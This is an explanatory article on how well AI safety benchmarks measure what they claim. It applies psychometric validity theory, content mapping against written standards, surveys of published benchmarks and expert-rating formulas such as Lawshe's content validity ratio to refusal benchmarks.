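# How well AI safety benchmarks measure what they claim: validity, alignment indices, content mapping and expert review

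## What a benchmark score claims and what validity means

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring how an AI system responds to them. Developers, academics and government institutes use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots, on behaviours such as refusing to help with a crime. The result is usually one number per model, and people base decisions on it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model by its systemic risk. They add that if the benchmarks miss the risk, the classification may be meaningless and create a false sense of security.

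Psychometrics, the study of measuring people with tests, has dealt with this kind of problem for over a century in intelligence tests, school examinations and personality questionnaires. Its central concept is validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a test score.

### From 95 refusals to a claim about safety

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 harmful prompts, such as requests for help with poisons or phishing emails. A model declines 95 of them, and its developer reports a safety score of 95%.

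The data here are 100 answers, each marked as a refusal or compliance. The claim is that the model reliably refuses harmful requests. The warrant is the reason for thinking that such data support such a claim. Here, it assumes that the prompts resemble the harmful requests people will actually send, that the marks are correct, and that the model responds to users as it did to the tester. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because the percentage alone doesn't support any of them.

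The claim also tends to broaden. "Safe" covers far more than refusing, and a model could decline all of the 100 prompts and still give wrong drug doses to patients who ask in good faith. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of something as broad as "safety". Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish measurement, evaluation and claim. Counting a model's harmful answers to medical questions is measurement, and interpreting the count as a sign of how safe the model is in a clinic is evaluation. Declaring the model trustworthy or ready for deployment is a claim, which may go well beyond what the count supports.

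### What validity is a property of

Evaluators infer a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests from its answers because they can't observe it directly, just as a psychologist infers anxiety from a questionnaire. An attribute inferred this way is called a construct. A criterion, by contrast, can be measured directly, such as the share of a particular set of 100 prompts that the model declines.

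The same 95 refusals are decent evidence that the model turns down blunt requests of this type, but poor evidence that it is fit for release. Validity is therefore a property of a particular interpretation of the score, and calling a benchmark "valid" without naming the interpretation is incomplete. The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

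Before Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists had mostly checked a test against a criterion. For example, an employer gives applicants a test with wooden blocks, later measures their work, and computes the correlation. The employer needs no theory of what the blocks measure. Cronbach and Meehl asked what to do when no satisfactory criterion exists. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only meant to predict sweating. But if someone claims the test measures proneness to anxiety, they need more evidence, because it might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. Further results can settle the question, such as a correlation of 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or career aims.

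They used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws, some of them only statistical, that tie a construct to observable behaviour and to other constructs. For a refusal benchmark, the author would have to write down in advance what else should hold if the score reflects a tendency to refuse harm. For instance, models with high scores should also decline harmful requests in other wordings, and should not just be the models that decline everything. The network must also be public. If one laboratory counts insults as harm and another counts only weapons, evidence that convinces the first that a test measures refusal of harm may not convince the second. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and a single failure seldom shows which.

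### Messick, Kane and the joint Standards

By the 1990s textbooks divided validity into separate kinds, and a test's publisher could pick whichever was easiest to show. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called this division fragmented and combined the kinds into a single judgement about what a score means. That judgement also covers the actions people base on the score and the consequences of those actions, intended or not. A benchmark author who follows Messick therefore has to look beyond correlations and consider what developers will do to their models once the score matters.

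From 1992 on, Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, made the task more practical with an argument-based approach. The evaluator writes out every inference between the raw performance and the final decision, then looks for evidence on each, beginning with the doubtful ones. If any inference fails, so does the argument, however strong the others are. For the 95 refusals, the inferences would run from the answers to the marks, from these 100 prompts to all prompts of the same kind, from those prompts to real conversations, and from real conversations to the decision to release.

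The profession's rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, also follows Messick and Kane in treating validity as a matter of interpretations of scores for stated uses. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published it together since 1966, according to AERA (2021), and the current edition dates from 2014. Under the *Standards*, a test's developer supplies evidence for the uses the developer intends, and anyone who wants to use the scores differently must supply evidence for the new use. A regulator who adopts a refusal benchmark that academics wrote for research would therefore have to supply evidence for the regulatory use.

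### Borsboom's objection

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and the world rather than a property of interpretations, and it doesn't depend on the evidence gathered so far. They conclude that research should examine how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

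This standard is hard for a benchmark author to meet, because models would have to differ in some real tendency to refuse harm, and that difference would have to cause the difference in their scores. Suppose one model declines because its training has taught it to recognise harm, another because certain words trigger a stock reply, and a third because it misunderstands half the prompts. All three may score 95%, but their scores have no common cause, so on Borsboom's account the benchmark does not measure one attribute across them. To show that it does, the author would need experiments, such as altering the tendency in copies of one model and checking that their scores change to match.

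The two camps disagree most clearly about tests that predict well for unknown reasons. Salaudeen and colleagues agree with the measurement theorists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen that if scores on olympiad mathematics reliably predict scores on college algebra, one may use them for that prediction even though nobody agrees on what the olympiad problems measure. Borsboom holds that successful prediction does not establish measurement. Using such a test for prediction seems reasonable while the models resemble those in the original study, but developers often change their training methods, and a correlation with no known cause can disappear when they do. For safety claims about new models, Borsboom's question about causes is therefore worth asking even where the answer is incomplete.

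### Two ways for a test to fail

Messick describes two threats to validity that he says affect every assessment. One is construct under-representation, which means the test is too narrow. If all 100 harmful prompts are single blunt questions in English, the benchmark leaves out users who split a request over ten messages or put it inside a short story, and the model's 95% score doesn't show how it responds to them.

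Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. If every harmful prompt contains a word like "bomb" or "kill", a model that declines whenever such a word appears will score high, but it will also refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Messick would call this irrelevant easiness, because an extraneous clue lets the test taker succeed. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores instead, as when a model declines politely in an unusual phrase that the scoring rule fails to recognise.

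What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admits that the question is contentious. Skill in communicating mathematics may distort a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". The same issue arises in safety benchmarks when a weak model agrees to help build a weapon and then produces nonsense. If the construct is willingness to help with harm, the model's incompetence is irrelevant and the response counts as a failure. But incompetence is part of the construct if the benchmark is meant to measure the danger the model poses.

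### The kinds of evidence

The 2014 *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence. Evidence from content concerns whether the items represent the domain, and usually comes from experts who sort the items into the parts of that domain. Evidence from response processes concerns how test takers arrive at their answers, such as whether pupils solve a mathematics problem by reasoning or by applying a memorised routine, or whether a model refuses a request because it is harmful or because it contains a keyword. It also covers how scorers reach their judgements. An examiner should ignore handwriting, and a language model that grades another model's answers should ignore their length and tone.

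Internal structure is how the items relate to one another. If refusal is a single tendency, models that decline more of the poison prompts should generally decline more of the phishing prompts. Relations to other measures include whether scores agree with other refusal tests, agree less with tests of something else, and predict behaviour in use.

Consequences are the most disputed source of validity evidence. A developer who trains a model to raise its refusal score may end up with one that refuses harmless medical questions. Under Messick's rule, such harm counts against the validity of the score if a flaw in the test caused it, here the absence of harmless prompts. If an accurate score led to an unwelcome decision, the problem is with policy.

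Few authors can collect all of this, so Salaudeen and colleagues prioritize evidence according to the claim being made. They also categorize it a little differently, distinguishing content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity. External validity concerns whether a result carries over to other settings. Response processes have no separate category. They then ask whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct, whether the benchmark measured that same thing, and, if not, whether the inference depends on an intermediate construct.

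Their worked example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a system answers such questions accurately, one mainly needs good coverage of the subjects and some sign that the result holds outside the test. To claim that it answers scientific questions in general, one also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict that wider performance, and they found none in the paper that introduced the test. To claim general reasoning ability, one needs every form of validity evidence. They note that the GPQA paper did not correlate scores with other explicit tests of reasoning, and that it remained unclear how much of a score came from knowledge or memorisation.

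| Claim | What the claim is about | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines new prompts of the same kind | The criterion the benchmark measures | Content and external |
| The model will rarely help real users do harm | A different criterion | Content, external, and proof that the score predicts conduct in use |
| The model has a general tendency to refuse harm | A construct | All five forms, above all construct validity |

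As its authors acknowledge, the scheme's grades for the strength of evidence are subjective, and explicit nomological networks for AI constructs are still missing. Without such a network, the last row of the table is hard to complete.

### Why a consistent score is not enough

Reliability is the consistency of scores: how closely a result would repeat on another day, with other items of the same kind, or under another scorer. Classical test theory treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

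reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*)

The term "true score" is misleading because *T* is only the average score a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the same test, so it includes the effect of any constant flaw in the test. If the word "bomb" triggers a refusal every time, it raises *T* without changing reliability.

Sampling error can mislead in the same way in the running example. If the 100 prompts are a random draw from a larger pool, 95 refusals are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate between about 89% and 98%. With 10,000 prompts from that pool and the same share of refusals, the range shrinks to between 94.6% and 95.4%. The estimate is now very precise, but if the pool holds only blunt English questions, it doesn't measure what the benchmark claims to measure.

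Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may lower validity. For example, 100 paraphrases of a single question about explosives would agree almost perfectly but cover almost nothing. Cronbach and Meehl could not reduce validity to a single coefficient, but they could set bounds using squared correlations, which give the share of variance two measures have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, about 36% is tentatively relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%.

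In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. He adds that without valid measures, even replicable results are uninformative.

### Two meanings of alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means the match between what a system does and what people intend, while in educational testing it means the match between a test's content and a written standard, such as a curriculum. This second sense, test-to-standard alignment, is a property of the test and doesn't show whether any model behaves well. A refusal benchmark could follow a company's usage policy line by line while every model tested fails it. If the policy were bad, a perfectly matched benchmark would give high scores to bad conduct.

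Education has the longest record of checking this match because United States law required it. Martone and Sireci (2009), in *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum, Assessment, and Instruction*, explain that under the No Child Left Behind legislation of the early 2000s, states had to show how their tests aligned with their own academic standards to make what the law called adequate yearly progress. Specialists supplied the methods, including Norman Webb's criteria and Andrew Porter's numerical index. Martone and Sireci regard alignment studies as an extension of older work on content validity, in which experts sorted items into broad areas like "earth science". Alignment studies often match each item to one detailed objective.

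An American state that tests ten-year-olds in arithmetic can start from a published objective, such as reading, writing, ordering and comparing numbers up to 1,000,000. AI benchmark developers often start with much less. Branford and Kraft cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept being measured or no definition.

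## Defining the behaviour to be measured

Before anyone can judge whether an item belongs in a benchmark, the author has to say what the benchmark should cover, which test developers call its domain. For a refusal benchmark, the domain might be all requests that a model should decline under its company's usage policy. The author then has to specify which requests those are, what forms they take and how much each kind matters.

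### Four aspects of content validity

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, divide content validity into domain definition, domain representation, domain relevance and the soundness of the test's construction. Messick and others objected to the term "content validity" because validity concerns the interpretation of a test's scores, not its contents. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond keep the term because practitioners and lay readers understand it.

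Defining the domain makes a construct concrete enough to write items for. School test authors list the content areas, the objectives within each area and the kinds of thinking the test should call for, usually from the curriculum. Licensing exam authors start from a practice analysis, a study of what people in the job do. Benchmark authors can use a usage policy in place of the curriculum and records of real conversations in place of the practice analysis. Independent experts then judge whether the definition fits the prevailing understanding of the field and which important parts it omits. The definition should also list any parts of the domain that are too hard to test.

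Representation is how fully a benchmark's items cover the domain, and relevance is whether each item belongs in it. If a benchmark for refusing harmful requests contained only 100 requests for poison recipes, every item would be relevant, but the set would represent the domain badly because it covers only one kind of harm. Adding 50 general chemistry questions would make the benchmark less relevant without improving its coverage.

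To construct a test soundly, the developer has content experts check the items for accuracy, measurement specialists check the wording, and other reviewers look for material that might offend or favour some group. The developer then tries the items out and drops those that perform badly. The developer must also justify the format. For example, if a refusal benchmark presents harmful requests as multiple-choice questions about what an assistant should do, the developer has to explain why picking the right option shows how the model responds when a user actually makes the request.

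Experts judge how well a benchmark represents a behaviour by comparing it with the definition, so they can't detect a gap that is also in the definition. If the definition leaves out tools, such as an email account that the model can operate, experts may rate the coverage as complete even though the benchmark never tests what the model does with them.

### The blueprint and the content map

A test blueprint sets how many items cover each part of the domain. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond illustrate one with an imaginary mathematics test of 100 items, in which 25 cover number sense, 35 cover patterns, functions and algebra, and 40 cover geometry and measurement. The same items are also divided by cognitive demand, the kind or depth of thinking required: 25 test knowledge and comprehension, 35 test application, and 40 test analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Each item is classified both ways, so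 one geometry item may require pupils to recall a formula and another to analyse an unfamiliar figure.

The finished items in a test may not match its blueprint. Martone and Sireci describe a review method from Achieve, an American education organisation, that begins by comparing each item with the objective the blueprint assigns to it. If a state has no blueprint, Achieve constructs one. If reviewers decide that items labelled as number sense really test algebra, the test has more algebra than its developers planned and too few items on number sense. Reviewers using the same check on a safety benchmark might find that half the prompts in its "weapons" category are about gun law.

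Sorting the items produces a content map, a table that assigns each item to a part of the written standard. Andrew Porter's method for American schools, the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum, uses a grid with topics on one side and five kinds of cognitive demand on the other: memorise; perform procedures; communicate understanding; solve non-routine problems; and conjecture, generalise or prove. Reviewers place every test item and every objective from the standard in this grid. Each cell then holds a proportion of the test and a proportion of the standard, so anyone can compare the two cell by cell.

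Porter's five categories of cognitive demand describe what pupils do, so a refusal benchmark needs its own categories. One useful distinction is between judging a single message and keeping track of a harmful purpose across several messages or actions.

### A 20-item example

Suppose a company writes a standard with three areas. Area A covers direct harmful requests, B covers harmful requests hidden in a longer context, and C covers harmful actions with tools. Each area has a single-turn objective, where the model faces one message, and a multi-step objective, where the harm unfolds over several messages or actions. The company gives each of the six objectives a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

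In area A, a single-turn item might ask directly for a poison recipe, and a multi-step item might ask for the ingredients first and the quantities later. In area B, the request might be part of a long story, or emerge gradually as the user and the model write a story together. In area C, an item might tell the model to delete a colleague's files, or give it a task that requires it to find someone's address, write a phishing email and send it.

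An academic group has meanwhile published a benchmark of 20 items. The table sets its content map beside the standard.

| Objective | Weight in the standard | Items the weight calls for | Items in the benchmark | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, single-turn | 0.20 | 4 | 12 | 0.60 |
| A, multi-step | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, single-turn | 0.10 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| B, multi-step | 0.20 | 4 | 2 | 0.10 |
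| C, single-turn | 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C, multi-step | 0.30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

All 20 items are relevant, but 18 of them are single-turn, and the standard gives single-turn objectives a weight of only 0.40. The objective with the most weight, multi-step harm with tools, has no items. A model that handled every single-turn case correctly and failed every multi-step one would score 90% (18 out of 20) on the benchmark, but only 40% if each objective counted according to its weight.

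The weights need a justification, because a different set could lead to a different verdict on the same benchmark. The company might base them on the severity of the harms, expert opinion or how often each kind of request occurs in real use.

### How finely to divide the standard

How well a benchmark matches a standard also depends on how finely the standard is divided. In the example, area B has a total weight of 0.30 and makes up 0.30 of the benchmark, so it matches exactly at the level of areas. Splitting B into its two objectives shows that the single-turn objective has twice the share it should have and the multi-step objective has half. If all three areas are merged into "refuses harmful requests", all 20 items match and nothing appears to be missing.

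Very fine divisions cause a different problem. If the company distinguished ten types of harm within each of the six objectives, it would have 60 cells, and 20 items would leave at least 40 of them empty. The author would then have to write a far longer benchmark, or treat the items as a sample and explain how it was drawn.

Vaguely worded objectives can make a test look better or worse aligned with them, depending on the review method, so a benchmark author can't count on a review to expose the vagueness. According to Martone and Sireci, when Norman Webb compared tests with standards in four American states in 1999, a broadly worded objective counted as assessed as soon as one item matched it, regardless of what else the objective contained. Rothman and colleagues applied Achieve's method in five states and found that states with objectives written in general terms got low ratings, because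 reviewers found it harder to match items to them accurately.

A sensible rule is to split an objective when a model could plausibly pass one part and fail the other. That justifies separating single messages from chains of actions, and perhaps English from other languages. There is less reason to separate requests for different poisons.

### How 445 benchmarks define their targets

Complaints about unclear targets in AI benchmarks predate the recent reviews. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recounts that Blodgett and colleagues (2021) raised concerns about how stereotypes are framed in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two datasets meant to detect bias in language models, and about the reliability of their data. It adds that both datasets cover a limited range of identities, and that each one's scores depend so much on its own format that they hardly carry over to other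 datasets. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues also stressed the importance of construct validity in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem on a much larger scale and is the source of Branford and Kraft's figure on contested and missing definitions. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened titles and abstracts, leaving 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 for the full review. In a trial on 50 articles, the model's decisions matched a human's on 47, and it excluded one of the nine articles that the human had included.

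The coding scheme builds on Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. "Phenomenon" is Bean and colleagues' word for the thing to be measured. Reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims in each article. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. For the 20-item example, the phenomenon would be refusal of harm as the company defines it, and the metric would be the share of items the model handles correctly.

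Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined their phenomenon. The reviewers also judged whether each phenomenon had a widely accepted or a contested definition. The review's text describes 47.8% of the definitions as contested, while its appendix lists 225 contested, 203 widely agreed and 27 with no definition. About half are contested either way. Bean and colleagues single out AI alignment benchmarks because these often target disputed concepts such as "harmlessness".

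Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Another 28.5% relied entirely on constructed tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and answering questions about what its participants believe. A constructed task can be a good test, but its author has to show that performance on it is evidence about the behaviour being measured.

Benchmark authors also chose items in ways that made it hard to argue that the items were representative. Bean and colleagues report that 27.0% used convenience sampling, meaning that they took whatever data were easily available. Elsewhere the article counts this 27.0% separately from a further 12.3% who used only convenience sampling, so the true share may be nearer 39%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers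 that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark that borrows them can't predict how well a model handles large numbers. A safety benchmark would have a similar problem if it reused an old list of harmful prompts because it was on the internet, since the list would reflect whatever its compilers found interesting. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a 20-item benchmark, chance could easily explain why one model passes 18 items and another passes 16, yet a table of scores would rank the first model higher.

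The reviewers judged claims to be consistent with the benchmark's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Claims seldom went beyond the definitions, so the problem lies more with the definitions themselves. It is also easy to make claims that fit a vague definition.

Bean and colleagues' own measurements were shaky in places. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and on whether the article defined its phenomenon they agreed only 54% of the time. The study corrects for chance with the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

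kappa = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the observed share of agreement and *k* is the number of possible answers. With two answers and 53.7% agreement, kappa is 0.07, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people who each said "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree about 66% of the time. The reviewers evidently had no shared idea of what counts as a definition, so the 78.2% deserves little weight. Agreement was also poor on sampling methods, at 38% with a kappa of 0.12. Across all 30 questions the average kappa was 0.52. Bean and colleagues call this moderate and accept that the interpretive questions need better definitions.

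The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including tests that developers use on their own models.

### The checklist

Bean and colleagues used the review to draw up a checklist with eight headings. Benchmark authors should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, build a representative dataset, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (test questions that end up in a model's training data), use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity.

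Under the first heading, an author gives a precise operational definition, states which aspects it excludes, and identifies any components and measures them separately. The 20-item example would need a definition of "harmful", a statement that it has no multi-step items with tools, and separate scores for A, B and C. Under the heading on measuring only the phenomenon, the author adds controls. If the tool items require the model to write commands in a strict format, the author should first test that skill on harmless tasks, so that a failure to write the commands isn't mistaken for caution.

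Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, which they consider generally valid for school mathematics. The GSM8K paper describes what the problems contain and attributes their difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each contributes and explaining how mathematics problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. They also recommend that benchmark developers publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item they skip. The advice is sensible, but it rests on expert judgement, and Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow it predict behaviour better.

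### What safety benchmarks cover

Only 8.1% of the articles in that review were about alignment. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at 210 safety benchmarks, in a broad sense that includes bias, privacy and resistance to attack. They searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, and read benchmarks in batches until new ones revealed no new patterns. That happened after 160, and they went on to 210 to make sure. Their main counts are these:

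| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Score mainly or only by pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Ground definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
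| Justify those degrees on principle | 14 | 7% |

The 38% figure matters most for domain definition. An author who uses an outside framework gives readers something to check the items against, but an author can also write a careful definition from scratch, so the other 62% are not all badly defined. The 34% figure is harder to excuse, because stating what a benchmark omits takes only a sentence. Yu and colleagues give the example of a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. If its developers state that it excludes manipulation over several turns, a company deciding whether to release a model knows it still has to test for that.

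To get the 81% figure, Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by whether anyone was already watching for the risk and whether anyone understood it. Of these, 170 test familiar risks with fixed triggers. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate, for instance by automatically altering prompts until one works. Five cover problems that other fields have documented but safety testing mostly ignores, such as a model's loss of accuracy on data unlike its training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw, including LLMArena, which has several models interact.

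Some of this imbalance is inherent in the method. A blueprint can only assign items to parts of the domain that someone has already thought of, so any benchmark with a proper content map will mostly test predefined risks. This is a fair way to check compliance with a policy, but it becomes a problem when a developer presents the score as evidence of general safety. A benchmark author can reduce the problem by adding open-ended searches for failures alongside the fixed items.

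Pass-or-fail scoring counts every failure equally unless the author adds weights. In the 20-item example, a model that gives away a recipe for a mild irritant loses as many points as one that sends a phishing email to a whole company. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 14 base the grades on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The grades in the others are based on the authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or have no stated basis. Yu and colleagues also criticise HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful requests, for merging very different kinds of harm into one attack success rate.

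The invented benchmark, with 18 single-turn items out of 20, is only a slight exaggeration, given the single-turn figure of 68%. Yu and colleagues argue that single exchanges poorly represent safety-critical use, where people talk to a model at length and within institutions such as clinics.

These counts come from a looser procedure than the one Bean and colleagues used. Two authors practised on ten benchmarks and resolved their disagreements, then the whole team divided up the rest, with a second author checking each one. The team reports no coefficient of agreement and describes the numbers as indicative trends. It stopped adding benchmarks when it stopped finding new patterns, so the 210 are also not a random sample of all safety benchmarks. The 68% is probably the more reliable figure, because it is easy to see whether a benchmark uses one turn or several, whereas deciding whether its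 definition is "grounded" takes the kind of judgement on which Bean and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed.

### When nobody agrees on the definition

A benchmark author could reply that these reviews ask for the impossible, because concepts like fairness and harmlessness have no agreed definition to test the items against. For example, one author might call a model that screens job applications fair if it ranks identical CVs equally whatever the applicant's name, while another might call it fair only if it shortlists men and women in equal proportions. When the applicants' qualifications differ, a model can pass one test and fail the other, and no further research on the model will show which author is right.

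Yu and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that many harms exist only in relation to competing values, and that conflicts between those values surface in concrete situations. Whether a remark is hate speech, for example, depends on who says it and to whom. As an example of a test with too little context, they cite an item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias by Parrish and colleagues. The item mentions a doctor's two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits recently. A real medical question would come with clinical facts that change which answer is fair.

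The reply is strongest against one part of content validity, the domain definition. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond check a definition by asking whether it fits the prevailing view of experts, and that check can't succeed where there is no prevailing view. Experts can still judge representation and relevance, because for that they only need a written definition, even one they dislike. Teachers disagree about what ten-year-olds should learn, yet reviewers can check a test against the curriculum their state has adopted. For AI, company policies and laws can serve as standards for particular purposes.

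An author can say whose definition the benchmark uses. Yu and colleagues recommend stating whether the judgements of harm come from experts, a policy or the affected communities, and acknowledging choices that others might dispute. Bean and colleagues suggest adding a negative definition, which says what the concept is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. A refusal benchmark's definition could exclude refusals triggered only by a keyword. The benchmark would then need harmless messages containing such keywords, which improves the test even if people still disagree about exactly what counts as harm.

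When a behaviour has several serious definitions, the benchmark's author can measure each one and report the scores separately. The fair-hiring benchmark would then give two scores, and an employer could use the one that fits its legal duties. An average of the two would be harder to interpret than either score alone.

Some disputes also become easier to handle once the author states a hidden assumption. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) defines representativeness bias as a gap between the mix of social groups in a dataset and the mix in a known or assumed reference population. By this measure, BBQ under-represents Indigenous identities, which make up less than 2% of the dataset, relative to the United States population. The choice of the United States is debatable, and an author in India would choose differently, but once the reference population is fixed, anyone can count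 the items and get the same answer.

Disagreement among raters about what is harmful is also useful information. Yu and colleagues say that when demographic groups consistently rate the same scenario differently, the difference shows whose values the benchmark currently favours. Bean and colleagues likewise advise authors to consider the spread of ratings and whether it differs between groups. If 60% of raters call a joke harmful, labelling it harmful by majority vote hides the disagreement of the other 40%.

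Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark to show how developers can draw on existing standards. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe mental-health problems. They limited it to one country and one age group because risks vary between populations. They took four levels of severity from a clinical assessment for children and adolescents, and had experts convert these into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Their prompts include open disclosure, indirect hints, role-play and conversations over several turns, and they scored the replies on a published scale of therapists' competence. A clinician might object to the 0.4 weight or to judging a chatbot as if it were a therapist, but Yu and colleagues state both choices explicitly.

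Scores from different safety benchmarks aren't directly comparable when each benchmark defines safety differently. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single protocol that covers the several dimensions of safety and that developers apply consistently to leading models. Two developers can both report 95% for "harmlessness" after testing different behaviour under different definitions. Until they share a definition, a buyer who wants to compare the two models has to run the same benchmark on both.

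## Expert ratings of single items

An author who has defined the behaviour can ask people who know the subject whether each item fits the definition. For a refusal benchmark, the author might show toxicologists and lawyers each prompt and ask whether the company's policy tells a model to decline it. The author turns their answers into a number for each item, then revises or drops the items with low numbers. Test developers in education, nursing and personnel selection have used such ratings for decades. They have several formulas for calculating the number, which can lead to opposite decisions about an item from the same ratings.

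### Choosing and briefing the panel

*An Investigation of the Effectiveness of Three Judgmental Techniques* (Halsall, 1989) lists teachers, professors, curriculum supervisors, advanced students and practitioners as possible judges for school tests. A safety benchmark needs judges who know the harm in question, such as a fraud investigator for phishing prompts, and judges who know how users talk to chatbots. Item writers make poor judges because they already know what each item is supposed to test.

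Each expert needs the written definition, including what it excludes, and the item exactly as the model will receive it, with any earlier messages. Experts also need the scoring rule, because a good prompt doesn't help if the rule marks a sensible answer wrong. A short practice round exposes unclear instructions. The experts should then rate alone, so a senior member can't sway the others.

Some experts rate carelessly. Halsall describes a check that Ronald Hambleton and Daniel Eignor proposed in 1978, in which the test's author mixes in decoy items that belong to no part of the definition and counts how many each expert accepts. Hambleton and Eignor warned that this check favours overly critical judges, since someone who rejects everything will also reject every decoy. For a refusal benchmark, the decoys could be harmless questions about chemistry or banking.

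A longer definition does not necessarily make experts agree more closely with the author. Halsall recruited 84 judges for a geography test and 84 for a physical education test. Half received a short description of each topic with a sample question, and the other half also received details of the questions and answers allowed. She found no consistent difference in their ratings. Her judges knew these school subjects well, though, and a panel on a less familiar topic, such as harmful use of software tools, may need the longer version.

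### Lawshe's content validity ratio

In 1975, Charles Lawshe, an American industrial psychologist, published the first widely used formula. Civil rights law had pressured employers to show that their hiring tests matched the job. Lawshe feared that courts and enforcement agencies would decide what counted as good evidence if psychologists did not.

In his method, each expert calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio (CVR) uses only the number who say "essential":

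CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *n* is the number of experts who call the item essential. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* specifies that *N* is the number who responded to the item, whatever they answered. The ratio is 1 if everyone says "essential", 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If 8 of 10 experts call a prompt essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

Lawshe published a table of minimum values, which his colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated. The minimum for ten experts is 0.62, so the prompt narrowly fails with eight endorsements and would pass with nine. The table is meant to rule out agreement by chance. If ten experts each decided by tossing a coin, eight or more would choose "essential" in 56 of 1,024 cases, or 5.5% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%.

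Treating a random rating as a coin toss is an assumption. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, point out that Lawshe merged the two lower answers, which makes the chance of "essential" one half. If experts picked at random among all three answers, the chance would be one third. Eight or more endorsements would then happen by luck only about 0.3% of the time, and the prompt would pass easily.

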